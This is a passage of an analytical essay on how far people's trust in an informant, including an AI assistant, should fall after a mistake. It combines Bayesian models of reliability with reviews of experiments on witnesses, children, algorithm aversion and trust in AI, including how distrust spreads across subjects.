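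So both views predict that people will lose trust faster than they gain it, and we can't use Slovic's finding to choose between them. His method also favours large reactions, because respondents rated each item as though it were the only event and had no record to weigh it against. On both views, one failure can reduce trust most when the source has no record. People do seem to take background into account when they have it. *New Information and Social Trust* reports two surveys, published in 2002, in which respondents' general trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

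### Which mistakes are most telling

A mistake is stronger evidence that a source is unreliable when a good source would make it much less often than a bad one. The size of the error matters only as a clue to that difference. A clock that runs two minutes slow is still useful, but if a clock strikes thirteen, its owner should stop relying on the other twelve strokes as well, because a working clock never does that and something must be wrong with the mechanism.

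The clerk's errors can likewise be divided into slips, such as giving last year's date, and inventions, such as citing a law that doesn't exist. Suppose good clerks' 2% error rate consists of 1.9% slips and 0.1% inventions, and bad clerks' 40% consists of 10% slips and 30% inventions. A slip then lowers the chance that the clerk is good from 90% to 63%, and trust in the next answer from 94% to 84%. An invention lowers them to 3% and 61%. The figure of 72% was an average over both kinds of error, so a voter who knows which kind occurred shouldn't use it. The difference between the two results also justifies counting an invented law as worse than an outdated date, which the graded model did without justification.

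For the same reason, an error is stronger evidence that a source is bad when the source was confident. Suppose a good source is wrong 1% of the time when it says "certain" and 30% of the time when it says "probably", while a bad source uses the two words at random and is wrong 40% of the time with either. If the source said "certain" and was wrong, the likelihood ratio is 40 in favor of the source being bad, and a listener who was 90% confident that the source is good should drop to 18%. If the source said "probably" and was wrong, the ratio is only 1.3, and the listener should drop to 87%, because even a good source is wrong fairly often when it says "probably".

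Adults judge witnesses in much this way. Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues reported two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. When the key witness made no mistake, students found a witness who was "absolutely sure" more credible than a hesitant one. When the witness instead put the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did, students found the confident witness less credible than the hesitant one. In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and an unconfident witness. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities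 earlier that day, after which they preferred the unconfident one.

This use of confidence takes some sophistication. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with 5- and 6-year-olds in four experiments. Both groups considered informants' confidence and accuracy, but only the adults placed less trust in informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Why the source was wrong

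*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports two experiments that separate being wrong from having bad grounds. In one, 108 people read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who both identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was sure and the other was not. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after learning that the witnesses had picked the wrong man. The confident witness's rating fell from 4.38 to 2.67, while the unconfident witness's rose slightly, from 3.79 to 4.10.

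A tally of right and wrong answers can't account for that rise, since both witnesses had just acquired the same error. But the unconfident witness had expressed doubt about exactly the claim that proved false, and a source who knows where their knowledge runs out is worth listening to. (Seeing the two side by side may have helped as well, as the confident witness had just made such a poor impression.)

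Participants then learned that the real passenger had an identical twin, who was also a friend of the driver. The confident witness's rating recovered to 4.07, just below its starting point. In an earlier version of this experiment, by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, it had recovered fully.

In the other experiment, 109 people read about witnesses who had identified the right man. After participants learned that the identification was correct, the confident witness's rating rose from 4.42 to 4.79. It fell to 3.43 after security footage showed that the passenger had had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face. Although the confident witness had made no errors, his rating fell by most of the amount that his counterpart's had fallen after one confident error. The participants were evidently judging how the witness arrived at his answers, as they should under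 the two-type model. By the same reasoning, a clerk who guesses a deadline with the official calendar on the desk gives the voter cause for concern even if the guess is right.

Young children make similar allowances. In *Children's trust in previously inaccurate informants who were well- or poorly- informed*, Nurmsoo and Robinson (2008) had 67 children aged 3 to 5 look for a hidden toy with a puppet's help. The children excused a puppet's earlier errors when it had lacked the information it needed.

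An excuse restores reliability, however, only if the cause of the error is unlikely to recur. The twin is a good excuse because few passengers have one. But suppose the clerk read the deadline from a state leaflet that gave the wrong date. The clerk isn't to blame, but if the identity rules come from the same leaflet, the voter should doubt those too. Pasquini and colleagues raise the case of Tony Blair, who as British prime minister made claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion that turned out to be false. His reputation for trustworthiness suffered badly, even though it remained unclear whether he had misled the public or relied on faulty intelligence. People may have judged his honesty unfairly, but they had good reason to doubt his next claim about foreign weapons, because on either explanation the cause of the false claims was still in place.

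### Distrust as a penalty

Another argument for reacting strongly to a confident error is that the reaction discourages speakers from claiming certainty they don't have. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) gave the name *epistemic vigilance* to the capacities people use to avoid being misinformed while still learning from others. *Speaker trustworthiness* connects these capacities with commitment. A speaker who says "I'm certain" invites the listener to rely on the claim and accepts a loss of reputation if it proves false. The risk of that loss makes "I'm certain" informative. If listeners forgave confident errors as readily as hesitant ones, everyone would have a reason to sound certain.

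This justifies a penalty, which can be larger than the evidence alone would support. But the listener should keep the penalty separate from their estimate of whether the next answer will be right. A patient may leave a doctor who made a confident misdiagnosis, to discourage carelessness, and still think the doctor is right about most things. The penalty also discourages carelessness only if the speaker knows about it and cares. A voter who silently decides never to believe the clerk again deters nobody and loses some correct answers.

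### False in one thing, false in everything

For centuries, lawyers have argued about how much one falsehood should count, under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). In its strict form, the maxim required jurors to disregard all the testimony of a witness who had lied about any of it. Justice Joseph Story, writing for the US Supreme Court in *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), held that courts were bound to apply the maxim when a witness swore falsely to a fact he could hardly have been mistaken about.

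That condition restricts the maxim to lies, so the maxim does not apply to the clerk who honestly gives out the wrong deadline. In the two-type model, a lie has a far higher likelihood ratio than a mistake, because an honest witness often misremembers a time or a colour but seldom lies under oath.

Few courts now treat the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") as binding. Under New York's model jury instruction, jurors who find that a witness intentionally testified falsely about a material fact may disregard all of that witness's testimony or only the untruthful part. California's instruction is similar. In *Nisar Ali v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1957), the Supreme Court of India held that the maxim is a rule of caution rather than a rule of law, and Indian courts routinely try to separate the true parts of a witness's evidence from the false.

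The best-known attack on the maxim came from John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on the law of evidence in the early twentieth century. He thought it unsound, because someone who lies on one point may well tell the truth on the others, and useless, because jurors are free to disbelieve a witness anyway. He also thought it harmful, because jurors could misunderstand how much weight to give it and lawyers used trivial faults in its wording to demand new trials.

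Defenders of the permissive version can accept the first of these objections and still hold that a lie is strong evidence. How strong depends on why the witness lied. A man who saw a robbery may lie about why he was on that street at midnight to hide a visit to a lover, yet describe the getaway car truthfully because he has no motive to invent it. But if he lied to hide that he is a business rival of the accused, the jury has good reason to doubt his description of the car as well.

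## How people react to an AI's first mistake

In both models, a single mistake can justify losing most of one's trust in an informant or almost none, depending on what one knew beforehand. To show that people overreact to an AI's mistake, a researcher therefore has to work out how far their trust should have fallen, not just observe that it fell, and few have tried. Even so, the idea that people are too hard on machines became well known, largely because of a set of experiments from 2015.

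### Algorithm aversion

Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple statistical formulas usually predict things like students' grades better than human experts do, yet people often go with the expert. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference and proposed that it arises because people lose confidence in a formula faster than in a person after seeing mistakes. They suggested that a driver who picks a bad detour will probably shrug it off, but a driver whose GPS picks the same detour may be reluctant to use the GPS again.

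In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and used details from real students' applications to predict how well each had done, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same predictions. One group then saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results, a second made their own 15 predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Finally, everyone chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

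Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat their own predictions. This cost them money, since the model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own predictions would have earned them $1.38. The pattern held when people predicted how many airline passengers left each US state, a task on which the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. It also held when people chose between the model and another participant's predictions.

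The model would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it came within five percentiles less than one time in five. Someone who watched 15 predictions probably saw about twelve misses, so these results don't show how people react to a single error. The model was also only slightly more accurate than placing every student at the 50th percentile, which would have missed by about 25 percentiles on average, compared with about 23 for the model and about 27 for the participants.

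Participants therefore had good reason to lose confidence in the model, and their confidence fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was to stay about as confident in themselves as before, though their own predictions were worse than the model's. Those who had seen the model's results ended up about equally confident in both, and most then bet on their own predictions. The 2015 experiments show that people chose badly between two sources, but they don't show that trust in the model fell too far.

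Later work made the aversion look less general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The 2015 data showed a sign of this, as participants who hadn't seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in themselves. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

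Han and Ko (2025) propose in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* that people expect a lot of an algorithm until they see it fail, which would explain how the two findings fit together. They draw on what earlier researchers called the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that a machine will perform flawlessly, so that any error means something is fundamentally wrong with it. Someone who expects this is in effect using a model like Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a reliable source never errs. That model suits a pocket calculator but not an AI assistant, so a user who stops using an assistant for this reason may be reasoning correctly from the false assumption that a reliable assistant never makes mistakes.

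### One wrong answer among right ones

The experiment closest to the case of the wrong registration deadline comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. After each answer, participants rated their overall trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and more and more slowly later. In their comments, participants expressed lasting distrust despite the later correct answers.

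Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage to trust. The shape of the trust curve is not evidence of such damage, because the graded model predicts much the same shape. In that model, someone who starts at Beta(9, 1), or 90% trust, rises to 92% after two correct answers and falls to 85% after an error. Of the 17 correct answers that follow, the first adds 1.1 points and the last adds only 0.2, because each answer is a smaller part of a growing record.

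Failing to get back to the old level would be better evidence of overreaction. This person should be back at 92% after eleven more correct answers. Someone who started with no idea how good the model was, at Beta(1, 1), should need only three. For either of them, 17 correct answers are more than enough, and a participant who still held the third question against the model at the twentieth was being too harsh. (Someone who started with a hundred answers' worth of evidence at 95% would need 20, but would have lost only about one point to begin with.)

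Overall trust also recovered far more slowly than the ratings of individual answers. This is reasonable, because a wrong answer to question three remains a reason to be a little less sure of the model, even though it is no reason to mark down a correct answer to question four.

The experiment also compared three remedies: showing the model's confidence scores, explaining what the system can do, and letting users give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered equally well with all three. But only about 23 people received each remedy, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Every participant got one of the three, so the experiment also can't show whether any of them works better than doing nothing.

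Han and Ko found that a single error in an AI's financial advice reduced people's trust in it. Their 294 participants used an AI adviser over three rounds, and the researchers varied whether the advice was accurate and whether an explanation followed an error. One error accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust between participants. If the groups were of equal size, average trust was about 0.8 standard deviations lower among people who saw the error than among those who didn't, which psychologists would call a large effect. People who knew more about finance reacted more strongly.

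A large effect may still be reasonable. Participants had very little evidence about the adviser after only three rounds, and in the graded model, one error lowers trust by 17 percentage points for someone who starts at Beta(1, 1). We can't compare that figure with the result, because a standard deviation of trust ratings doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

### A robot that fails once, then twice

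A person's trust ratings may not match their choices. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a small wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot. The robot fetched a brick successfully and later failed a delivery. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure.

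A fall of nearly 20 points after one failure may be reasonable, because these students had seen the robot do very little. Suppose they started at 65% with about two observations' worth of evidence. The graded model would put them at 77% after the success and then 58% after the failure, very close to what they reported. The match may be partly luck, since the questionnaire also asked about things like whether the robot was friendly.

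After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance, though it had already apologised when they were asked. After a second failure, in a task where the robot counted the remaining bricks, 63% said they would.

The robot had also succeeded at that second task before failing, so its record went from one success in two attempts to two in four. In the graded model, trust would have fallen by only about three points. Some participants who gave up on the robot explained that it had made "two errors in two simple tasks", which leaves out both successes. They may have been counting errors without counting attempts, the habit that Pasquini and colleagues could not rule out in 4-year-olds. Or they may have had a fixed limit that two failures crossed.

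### Betting on an AI's answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, varied the number of errors directly. For each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on that judgment. They then found out whether they had won. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know the answers or look them up.

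The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to when it was right. After ten normal questions, some participants saw a run of confident errors (wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% or more). The questions then went back to normal. The table shows how bets changed after the run, and the average bet up to question 40 and after it.

| Confident errors | Change in bet | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
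|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents |

One confident error lowered bets by half a cent, which could be chance. Five errors lowered bets by 1.4 cents, and the participants who saw them were betting no more in the last 20 questions than they had before. Beyond five errors, the effect on bets levelled off or shrank, perhaps because people were learning not to rely on the AI's confidence.

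Some of the participants' lasting caution was justified, although Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow and treat the lost trust as damage, since these participants went on to win less money. On normal questions, every answer given with more than 55% confidence was correct, and a participant would have seen about five such answers in the first ten questions. Someone with no prior opinion about these answers should then estimate an 86% chance that the next one is correct. One confident error should cut this estimate to 75%, and five should cut it to 50%. After five errors, the remaining 45 questions would raise it only to about 83%, compared with 97% for someone who had never seen a confident error.

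A bet is also an awkward measure of trust. Participants bet on their own verdict about the answer, so someone certain that the AI was wrong should have bet the full ten cents on that. Wins and losses were equal in size, so anyone more than 50% sure of their verdict would have earned the most on average by always betting all ten cents. People who bet six cents were being careful with money as well as expressing a belief, and there is no way to convert half a cent into percentage points of trust.

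### Do people update at half speed?

Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to state their trust as a probability. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, each with ten questions. The AI was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. Their trust moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should have according to the benchmark.

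To calculate that benchmark for how far someone's trust should move, the researchers needed to know how much evidence lay behind the trust, which is the total a+b in the graded model. Before each task, they asked people what they would think of the AI's chances if its next answer turned out to be correct, and if it turned out to be wrong. They inferred a+b from the responses.

Suppose a participant starts at 80% and expects to drop to 60% after an error. In the graded model, that drop implies three answers' worth of evidence, so the researchers would use that total to calculate the participant's proper reactions. If the AI then erred and the participant dropped only to 70%, the analysis would count this as half the proper reaction.

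The result therefore shows that people moved about half as far as they had said they would. It doesn't show that they moved half as far as the evidence warranted. If this participant could have known from a published test that the AI was right 80 times in 100, the proper fall was less than one point, and a fall of ten points was a large overreaction. Perhaps people are simply bad at predicting their own reactions. Many of the answers to the hypothetical questions were unusable, for instance because they implied more trust after an error than after a correct answer, and the strictest analysis kept fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. (Looser rules gave nearly the same result.)

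The analysis also pools reactions to correct answers with reactions to errors. If a participant's trust stays near 50%, where the model prescribes equal steps up and down, the pooled figure is one half whether that person reacts fully to errors and ignores correct answers, does the reverse, or reacts half as much as prescribed to both. These three kinds of participant would react very differently to an assistant's first mistake. Trust would fall steadily in the one who ignores correct answers, but the analysis hides this drift by subtracting each participant's average change within a task. The finding is therefore compatible with people reacting too little to errors or exactly as they should.

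### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Trust ratings have no natural unit, so a big drop may only mean that the participant wanted to express disapproval. Choices can stay the same even when the beliefs behind them change a lot, as when 90% of the students offered another chance to a robot they now trusted much less. Biswas and colleagues found that ratings and choices were only loosely connected. When a participant's stated trust was ten points lower, the odds that they would give the AI the next question were only about 15% lower.

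The experiments also differed in how much evidence people had before the error. Martell and colleagues' participants had seen two correct answers, the robot's partners had seen one success, and the people placing bets had seen ten questions. All of them were new to the informant. A user who has checked forty answers from an assistant should react much less than any of them, but none of these experiments included such a user.

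Few of the studies compare people's reactions with a rational benchmark, and it isn't always clear what the benchmark would be. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out that if people don't know how an AI arrives at its recommendations, Bayes' rule doesn't single out one correct reaction unless we add assumptions about how people think the recommendations come about.

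Their own experiment shows that people can also go wrong by discounting an AI after a mistake they have only inferred. In it, 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Nobody told them whether the AI was right. The researchers picked out cases where the AI must have seemed obviously wrong, because the participant was at least 90% sure of one answer, the AI gave the other, and the participant hardly changed their estimate. On the next face, participants changed their estimate in response to the AI only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

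The AI had half as much influence after an apparent blunder, but this was partly because people who seldom listen to the AI contribute more of these cases, and they would seldom have listened on the next face anyway. When Kovach and colleagues allowed for differences between participants, the stage of the experiment and how sure people were about each face, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to less than one, which could be chance. The average distance that people moved toward the AI's opinion still fell by 0.7 points. A company that compared users who had complained about an error with users who hadn't would run into the same problem.

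On this evidence, people do lower their trust after an AI's first mistake, but nobody has shown that they generally lower it too much or too little. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a model still persuaded students 61% of the time after four known errors. Someone who began with a Beta(9, 1) prior should still have trusted the model at 64% after those errors. The experiment didn't test whether the students had good grounds for starting that high, so we can't tell from it whether they were too forgiving.

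### An experiment that would settle it

An experimenter could remove the doubt about the benchmark by controlling what participants know. For example, the experimenter could tell participants that half the simulated assistants in a pool are right 99% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, then draw one at random and show participants some of its correct answers before its first mistake. Bayes' rule then gives a single correct level of trust at every point.

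| Correct answers before the error | Correct trust just before the error | Correct trust just after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 98.9% |

The same error should lower trust by 27 points after five correct answers and by almost nothing after 20. Five correct answers are enough to make a participant think the assistant is probably good, but not enough to prevent a large drop in trust after an error that bad assistants make 40 times as often. Trust would fall too far in the last row among people who overreact to any mistake, and too little in the first two among people who are slow to change their minds. The same person could easily overreact in one case and underreact in the other, which would explain a lot of the disagreement between existing studies.

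Researchers should randomly assign participants to see either the error or another correct answer, to avoid the problem in the photograph experiment. Participants should state their trust as a probability and earn more for accurate estimates. They should then choose between accepting the next answer and paying a few cents to check it, with the price varying from question to question. This would measure trust and reliance in the same people and show whether a change in one produced a sensible change in the other.

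Real users don't know what pool their assistant came from, so the experiment would need a second version with a real assistant. Before the first question, participants could divide 100 points among levels of reliability, from very poor to nearly perfect. Putting all the points between 85% and 95% would indicate a firmer opinion than scattering them across the range. This would show how much evidence people think they have without asking them to predict their own reactions. The researchers would also have to follow some participants for weeks, because both models reduce trust least when the first error comes after months of good answers.

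The data that Biswas and colleagues collected could give a partial answer sooner. Their AI made one error in the ten picture questions, at a random point. Eighty of the 240 participants did that task first, so this was the first mistake they saw the AI make. Comparing their stated trust just before and just after the mistake would show how much one error lowered it, separately from the effect of correct answers.

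## Whether distrust should spread beyond the subject of the mistake

Most of the experiments described so far used only one kind of question. But an AI assistant answers questions about almost anything, so the user who caught the wrong registration deadline may next ask it to fix a spreadsheet formula. Knowing how much less to trust the assistant about voting doesn't settle how much less to trust it about spreadsheets.

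After an AI informant makes a mistake, a user can lower trust only in the subject where the mistake occurred (*domain-specific discounting*) or in everything the informant says (*domain-general discounting*). There is a good argument for each, but each becomes absurd if applied strictly.

### Keeping distrust local or letting it spread

If a cardiologist was wrong about how to fix a squeaky brake, few people would doubt her reading of a heart scan, which takes no knowledge of brakes. Likewise, the assistant needed one state's current rules to get the deadline right, but fixing a spreadsheet formula takes no such knowledge. If it got the deadline wrong because it found last year's page, the formula is no more likely to be wrong than before, and a user who refuses its help with the spreadsheet loses something useful for no reason. The two answers may also come from different models. Dhuliawala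 and colleagues point out that some products use different specialised models for different tasks, in which case carrying distrust from one task to another could be a mistake.

On the other hand, the assistant didn't have the right deadline and gave a date anyway. The missing date is a problem within one subject, but a readiness to answer without good grounds could affect any subject. If something in the model's training rewarded confident guesses about voting, it may well have rewarded confident guesses about spreadsheets too.

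Under strict domain-specific discounting, an assistant that had made mistakes in forty subjects would lose no trust in a forty-first. Anyone who favours this rule also has to say where a subject ends. The wrong deadline was a mistake about voting, but also about a date, one state's law, and something that changes from year to year. Under strict domain-general discounting, a misspelt village name would reduce trust in the assistant's arithmetic as much as a wrong sum would.

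### How to work out the right amount

The sensible amount of spread depends on how closely reliability in one subject goes with reliability in the other. Call the assistant's reliability on voting questions A and its reliability on spreadsheet questions B. The user is unsure of both, so their belief is spread over many possible pairs of values. As in the graded model, an error about voting multiplies the weight on each pair by 1 − A. Writing E[ ] for an average over the user's beliefs before the error, trust in the assistant about spreadsheets becomes

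(E[B] − E[AB]) / (1 − E[A])

E[AB] equals E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B). The last term is the *covariance*, which is positive if the user thinks that assistants that are good at voting questions tend to be good at spreadsheets. Substituting this in, and doing the same for voting, gives two simple results:

fall in trust about voting = Var(A) / (1 − E[A])

fall in trust about spreadsheets = Cov(A, B) / (1 − E[A])

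Var(A) is the *variance* of A, a measure of how unsure the user is about it. Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives

fall about spreadsheets = ρ × (s_B / s_A) × fall about voting

Here ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, is the *correlation* between the two reliabilities, and s_A and s_B are their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). If the user is equally unsure about both subjects, the standard deviations cancel, and the change in the estimate for subject B is the correlation times the change in the estimate for subject A.

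For example, suppose the error lowers the user's trust in the AI about voting by 12 points, from 80% to 68%, and the correlation is 0.3. Trust about spreadsheets should then fall by 3.6 points, perhaps from 85% to 81.4%. It wouldn't fall at all if the correlation were zero, as domain-specific discounting requires, and it would fall by the full 12 points if the correlation were 1, as domain-general discounting requires. The dispute between the two views is therefore mostly about the size of the correlation.

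Distrust should also spread further into subjects where the user has less experience with the assistant. People usually find out quickly whether a formula works, so someone who has used the assistant for spreadsheets all year may be only a third as unsure about its reliability on spreadsheets as on voting. The same error should then lower their trust in its spreadsheet answers by 1.2 points instead of 3.6. If they have never asked about tax and are 1.5 times as unsure about its reliability there as on voting, the error should lower their trust in its tax answers by 5.4 points, given the same correlation.

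This calculation assumes the user learns only that the voting answer was wrong, but in practice the user often also sees what kind of mistake it was. An invented law suggests that the assistant makes things up when it lacks information, so that mistake should lower trust on other subjects more than an outdated date would.

### What children conclude about other subjects

Three- and 4-year-olds seem to generalise a person's incompetence more widely than her expertise. In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, Koenig and Jaswal (2011) told 32 of them about two women, one supposedly an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else the experimenter knew. On film, this woman named the breeds of dogs in pictures ("That's a Basenji dog"), while the other only described the dogs ("That's a brown dog"). The women then gave conflicting names to new dogs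 or to unfamiliar man-made objects. Among children who had kept track of which woman was the expert, those asked about dogs favoured her 64% of the time, while those asked about man-made objects favoured her 44% of the time, which was no different from guessing.

Another 32 children heard that one woman knew less about dogs than anyone else the experimenter knew. They then watched her call four dogs cats ("That's a Basenji cat"), while the other woman made neutral remarks such as "That's a nice one". This time the children favoured the other woman in both subjects, 65% of the time about dogs and 67% about man-made objects. Koenig and Jaswal suggest that incompetence may have a "pitchfork effect", the reverse of the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality in someone assume they have others.

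The groups were small, with 12 to 14 children in each comparison, and the difference between expertise and incompetence only just reached statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, the children may have been reasoning sensibly. Knowing what a Basenji is takes a special interest, which gives people no particular advantage with kitchen gadgets. But "dog" is among the first words children learn, so an adult who calls four dogs cats probably has trouble with names in general. Koenig and Jaswal stress that the incompetent speaker's errors were confined to dogs, but the children never saw her name anything else.

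The percentages also don't measure how far the children's distrust spread, because a choice between two women shows only which one a child trusts more. A child could be equally likely to avoid someone in two subjects but distrust her much more in one of them. The experimenter also announced the woman's ignorance, and the film then showed it four times, so we can't infer from this experiment how far distrust would spread after a single error.

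Children may attribute a specific trait to an informant, such as knowing a lot of words, and apply it where it is relevant, or they may form a global impression of the person as good or bad and apply it to everything. Brosseau-Liard and Birch (2010) found that 5-year-olds, but not 4-year-olds, used a person's past accuracy to predict what she would know in related areas and whether she would behave kindly. Either process could explain the prediction about knowledge, but the one about kindness looks more like a global impression. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) suggest a narrower explanation, that preschoolers prefer accurate informants because they are beginning to understand other people as expert users of language.

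Children can probably both extend their distrust beyond the task an informant failed at and limit it to that task. Hermes, Behne and colleagues (2018), in *Children's selective trust decisions*, showed 75 children aged 4 and 5 two pairs of puppets. In one pair, a strong puppet lifted heavy things, such as a sack of potatoes, and a weak one couldn't lift even a cup. In the other, a knowledgeable puppet named objects expertly and an ignorant one got the names wrong. When choosing between the strong and weak puppets, the children favoured the strong one even to name an unfamiliar object. They also favoured the knowledgeable puppet over the ignorant one for lifting. But when choosing between the strong puppet and the knowledgeable one, they mostly picked the strong one to lift and the knowledgeable one to name objects.

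Hermes and colleagues conclude that children can reason about specific traits but rely on a global impression when it gives a clear answer. Their results fit this conclusion. When both puppets were skilled, only the 46 children who could say which puppet was strong and which was smart did better than chance. Yet children who knew the traits were no less likely to prefer the strong puppet for naming.

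A simpler explanation may account for much of this. If a child knows that one puppet is strong and the other weak, but nothing about their vocabularies, a faint belief that abilities go together is enough for the child to choose between them. Once one puppet has shown that it knows names, that evidence outweighs the faint belief. The children's preference was weaker when the skill was irrelevant to the job, as it should be if they expected a weak correlation. One result counts against this explanation. The researchers offered half of the children "both" as an answer, and these children gave it more often than the other children did, but no more often when the puppets' skills were irrelevant than when they were relevant.

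A mistake can lower adults' opinion even of a person's character. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, participants read about a physician, a mechanic and a financial adviser, and rated those who made a mistake as less moral than those who didn't. The descriptions said that each expert had first examined the case thoroughly, which makes it less likely that participants inferred carelessness. A correlation between competence and morality could partly justify the lower ratings, though an honest and careful mechanic's wrong diagnosis seems to reveal little about his morals.

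### Spread between subjects in experiments with AI

In one version of their betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues labelled each question as trivia or mathematics, and the simulated AI made a run of confident errors in only one of the two. Bets then fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on the other type, so a little over half of the effect spread. If participants' bets had tracked their trust exactly, and they had been equally unsure about both subjects, they would have been acting as if the correlation were about 0.56.

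But bets also reflect caution with money, and someone who has just lost several times in a row may bet less on everything. The experimenters could have tested this by also letting participants bet on coin tosses. If those bets fell as well after the errors, caution with money would explain some of the apparent spread of distrust.

The participants also had more reason to generalize than an ordinary user might, because the AI displayed its confidence in the same way for both types of question. After seeing high confidence beside a series of wrong sums, a participant could reasonably doubt it beside a trivia answer. The experiment also did not test the effect of a single mistake, which would presumably have been smaller in both subjects.

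Biswas and colleagues measured trust as a probability and tested how much of it carried over to a new task. Every 10 points of extra belief in the AI at the end of the old task predicted 3.0 extra points at the start of the new one, or 4.3 in a simpler analysis. The researchers consider this carryover irrational. They think the AI's accuracy can vary so much between tasks that a rational user would start afresh each time, so the figure should be zero.

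Reliability on two tasks can differ greatly and still be closely correlated, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose every assistant is 30 points worse at spotting grammar errors than at answering questions about pictures. A user who finds that one assistant is 5 points worse at pictures than expected should then expect it to be 5 points worse at grammar too. Leaving trust on the other task unchanged is correct only if performance on one task gives no information about performance on the other, and the participants had no reason to believe that about an AI they had just been using.

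By the formula above, carrying over 3 points in 10 is exactly right for someone who is equally unsure about both tasks and thinks the correlation is 0.3. It would be too much if the true correlation were 0.1 and too little if it were 0.6. To judge whether participants carried over too much or too little, the researchers would need to know how performance on these tasks is correlated among the AI systems that participants might have thought they were using. The experiment couldn't supply that figure because it included only one simulated AI. Some participants were certainly misled. Those who went straight from the picture questions, which the AI mostly got right, to the grammar questions had good reason to expect it to do well, even though it then got seven out of ten wrong.

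It is also unclear how much of the 3 points comes from carrying beliefs over. People who are generally trusting may give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next without connecting the two. The analysis partly adjusted for lasting differences between people, but it had only two observations per participant. Controlling for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking hardly changed the result, but the researchers don't report controlling for people's general tendency to trust automation. In a separate analysis, opening estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of that tendency.

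Better evidence comes from the order of the tasks, which the researchers randomised. Participants who had just done a task on which the AI was more accurate started the next one with higher expectations. Their personalities can't explain this, because the order was random. The link disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' stated beliefs, as expected if the AI's earlier performance mattered only by changing those beliefs. So people do carry trust between tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether they carry too much.

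### How people generalize from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows most clearly where distrust spreads after one mistake. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used test collections, covering subjects such as law, business and mathematics as well as puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

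In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, respondents mostly didn't change their estimates. This is some evidence that people practice domain-specific discounting, since two questions drawn at random from so many tasks seldom have much in common. Because the pilot produced little generalization to study, the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and chose more of those in later rounds. The final collection of 18,972 judgments therefore contains more generalization than a random sample would.

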